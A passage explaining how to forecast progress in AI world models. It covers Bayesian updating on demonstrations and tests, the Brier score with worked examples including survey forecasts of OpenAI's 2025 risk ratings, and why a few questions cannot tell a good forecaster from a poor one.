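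A forecaster who saw both the demonstration and the outside test could multiply the two ratios and reach 67%, but only if the two results were independent, which is probably not true of a demonstration and a test of the same model. Ten clips from one launch are certainly not independent. If the model had failed the outside test, the probability would have fallen from 20% to about 12%.

The games studio should act at any probability above 20%, so it would have reason to invest after either piece of good news. The robot maker needs to be about 98% sure that its simulator is good enough. If it starts at 20%, it would need evidence almost 200 times more likely to appear if the simulator is good enough than if it isn't, and no demonstration could provide that.

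### Scoring the forecasters

Once questions resolve, the Brier score measures how good the probabilities were:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a world model reaches 80 on VBench 2 in time, a forecaster who gave that a 70% chance scores 0.09, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. If no model does, they score 0.49 and 0.01. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

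The score gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

The survey of 421 people included questions on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risk in several areas during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

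Three questions are too few to judge a forecaster. Suppose a type of event happens 30% of the time, and one forecaster always says 30% while another always says 10%. The first is right, but it would take about 84 independent questions for the difference in their scores to stand out clearly from chance. Questions about world models are rarely independent, because one strong release can settle several at once. The State of AI Report, which publishes up to ten predictions a year across all areas of AI, took eight editions to reach 69 predictions.
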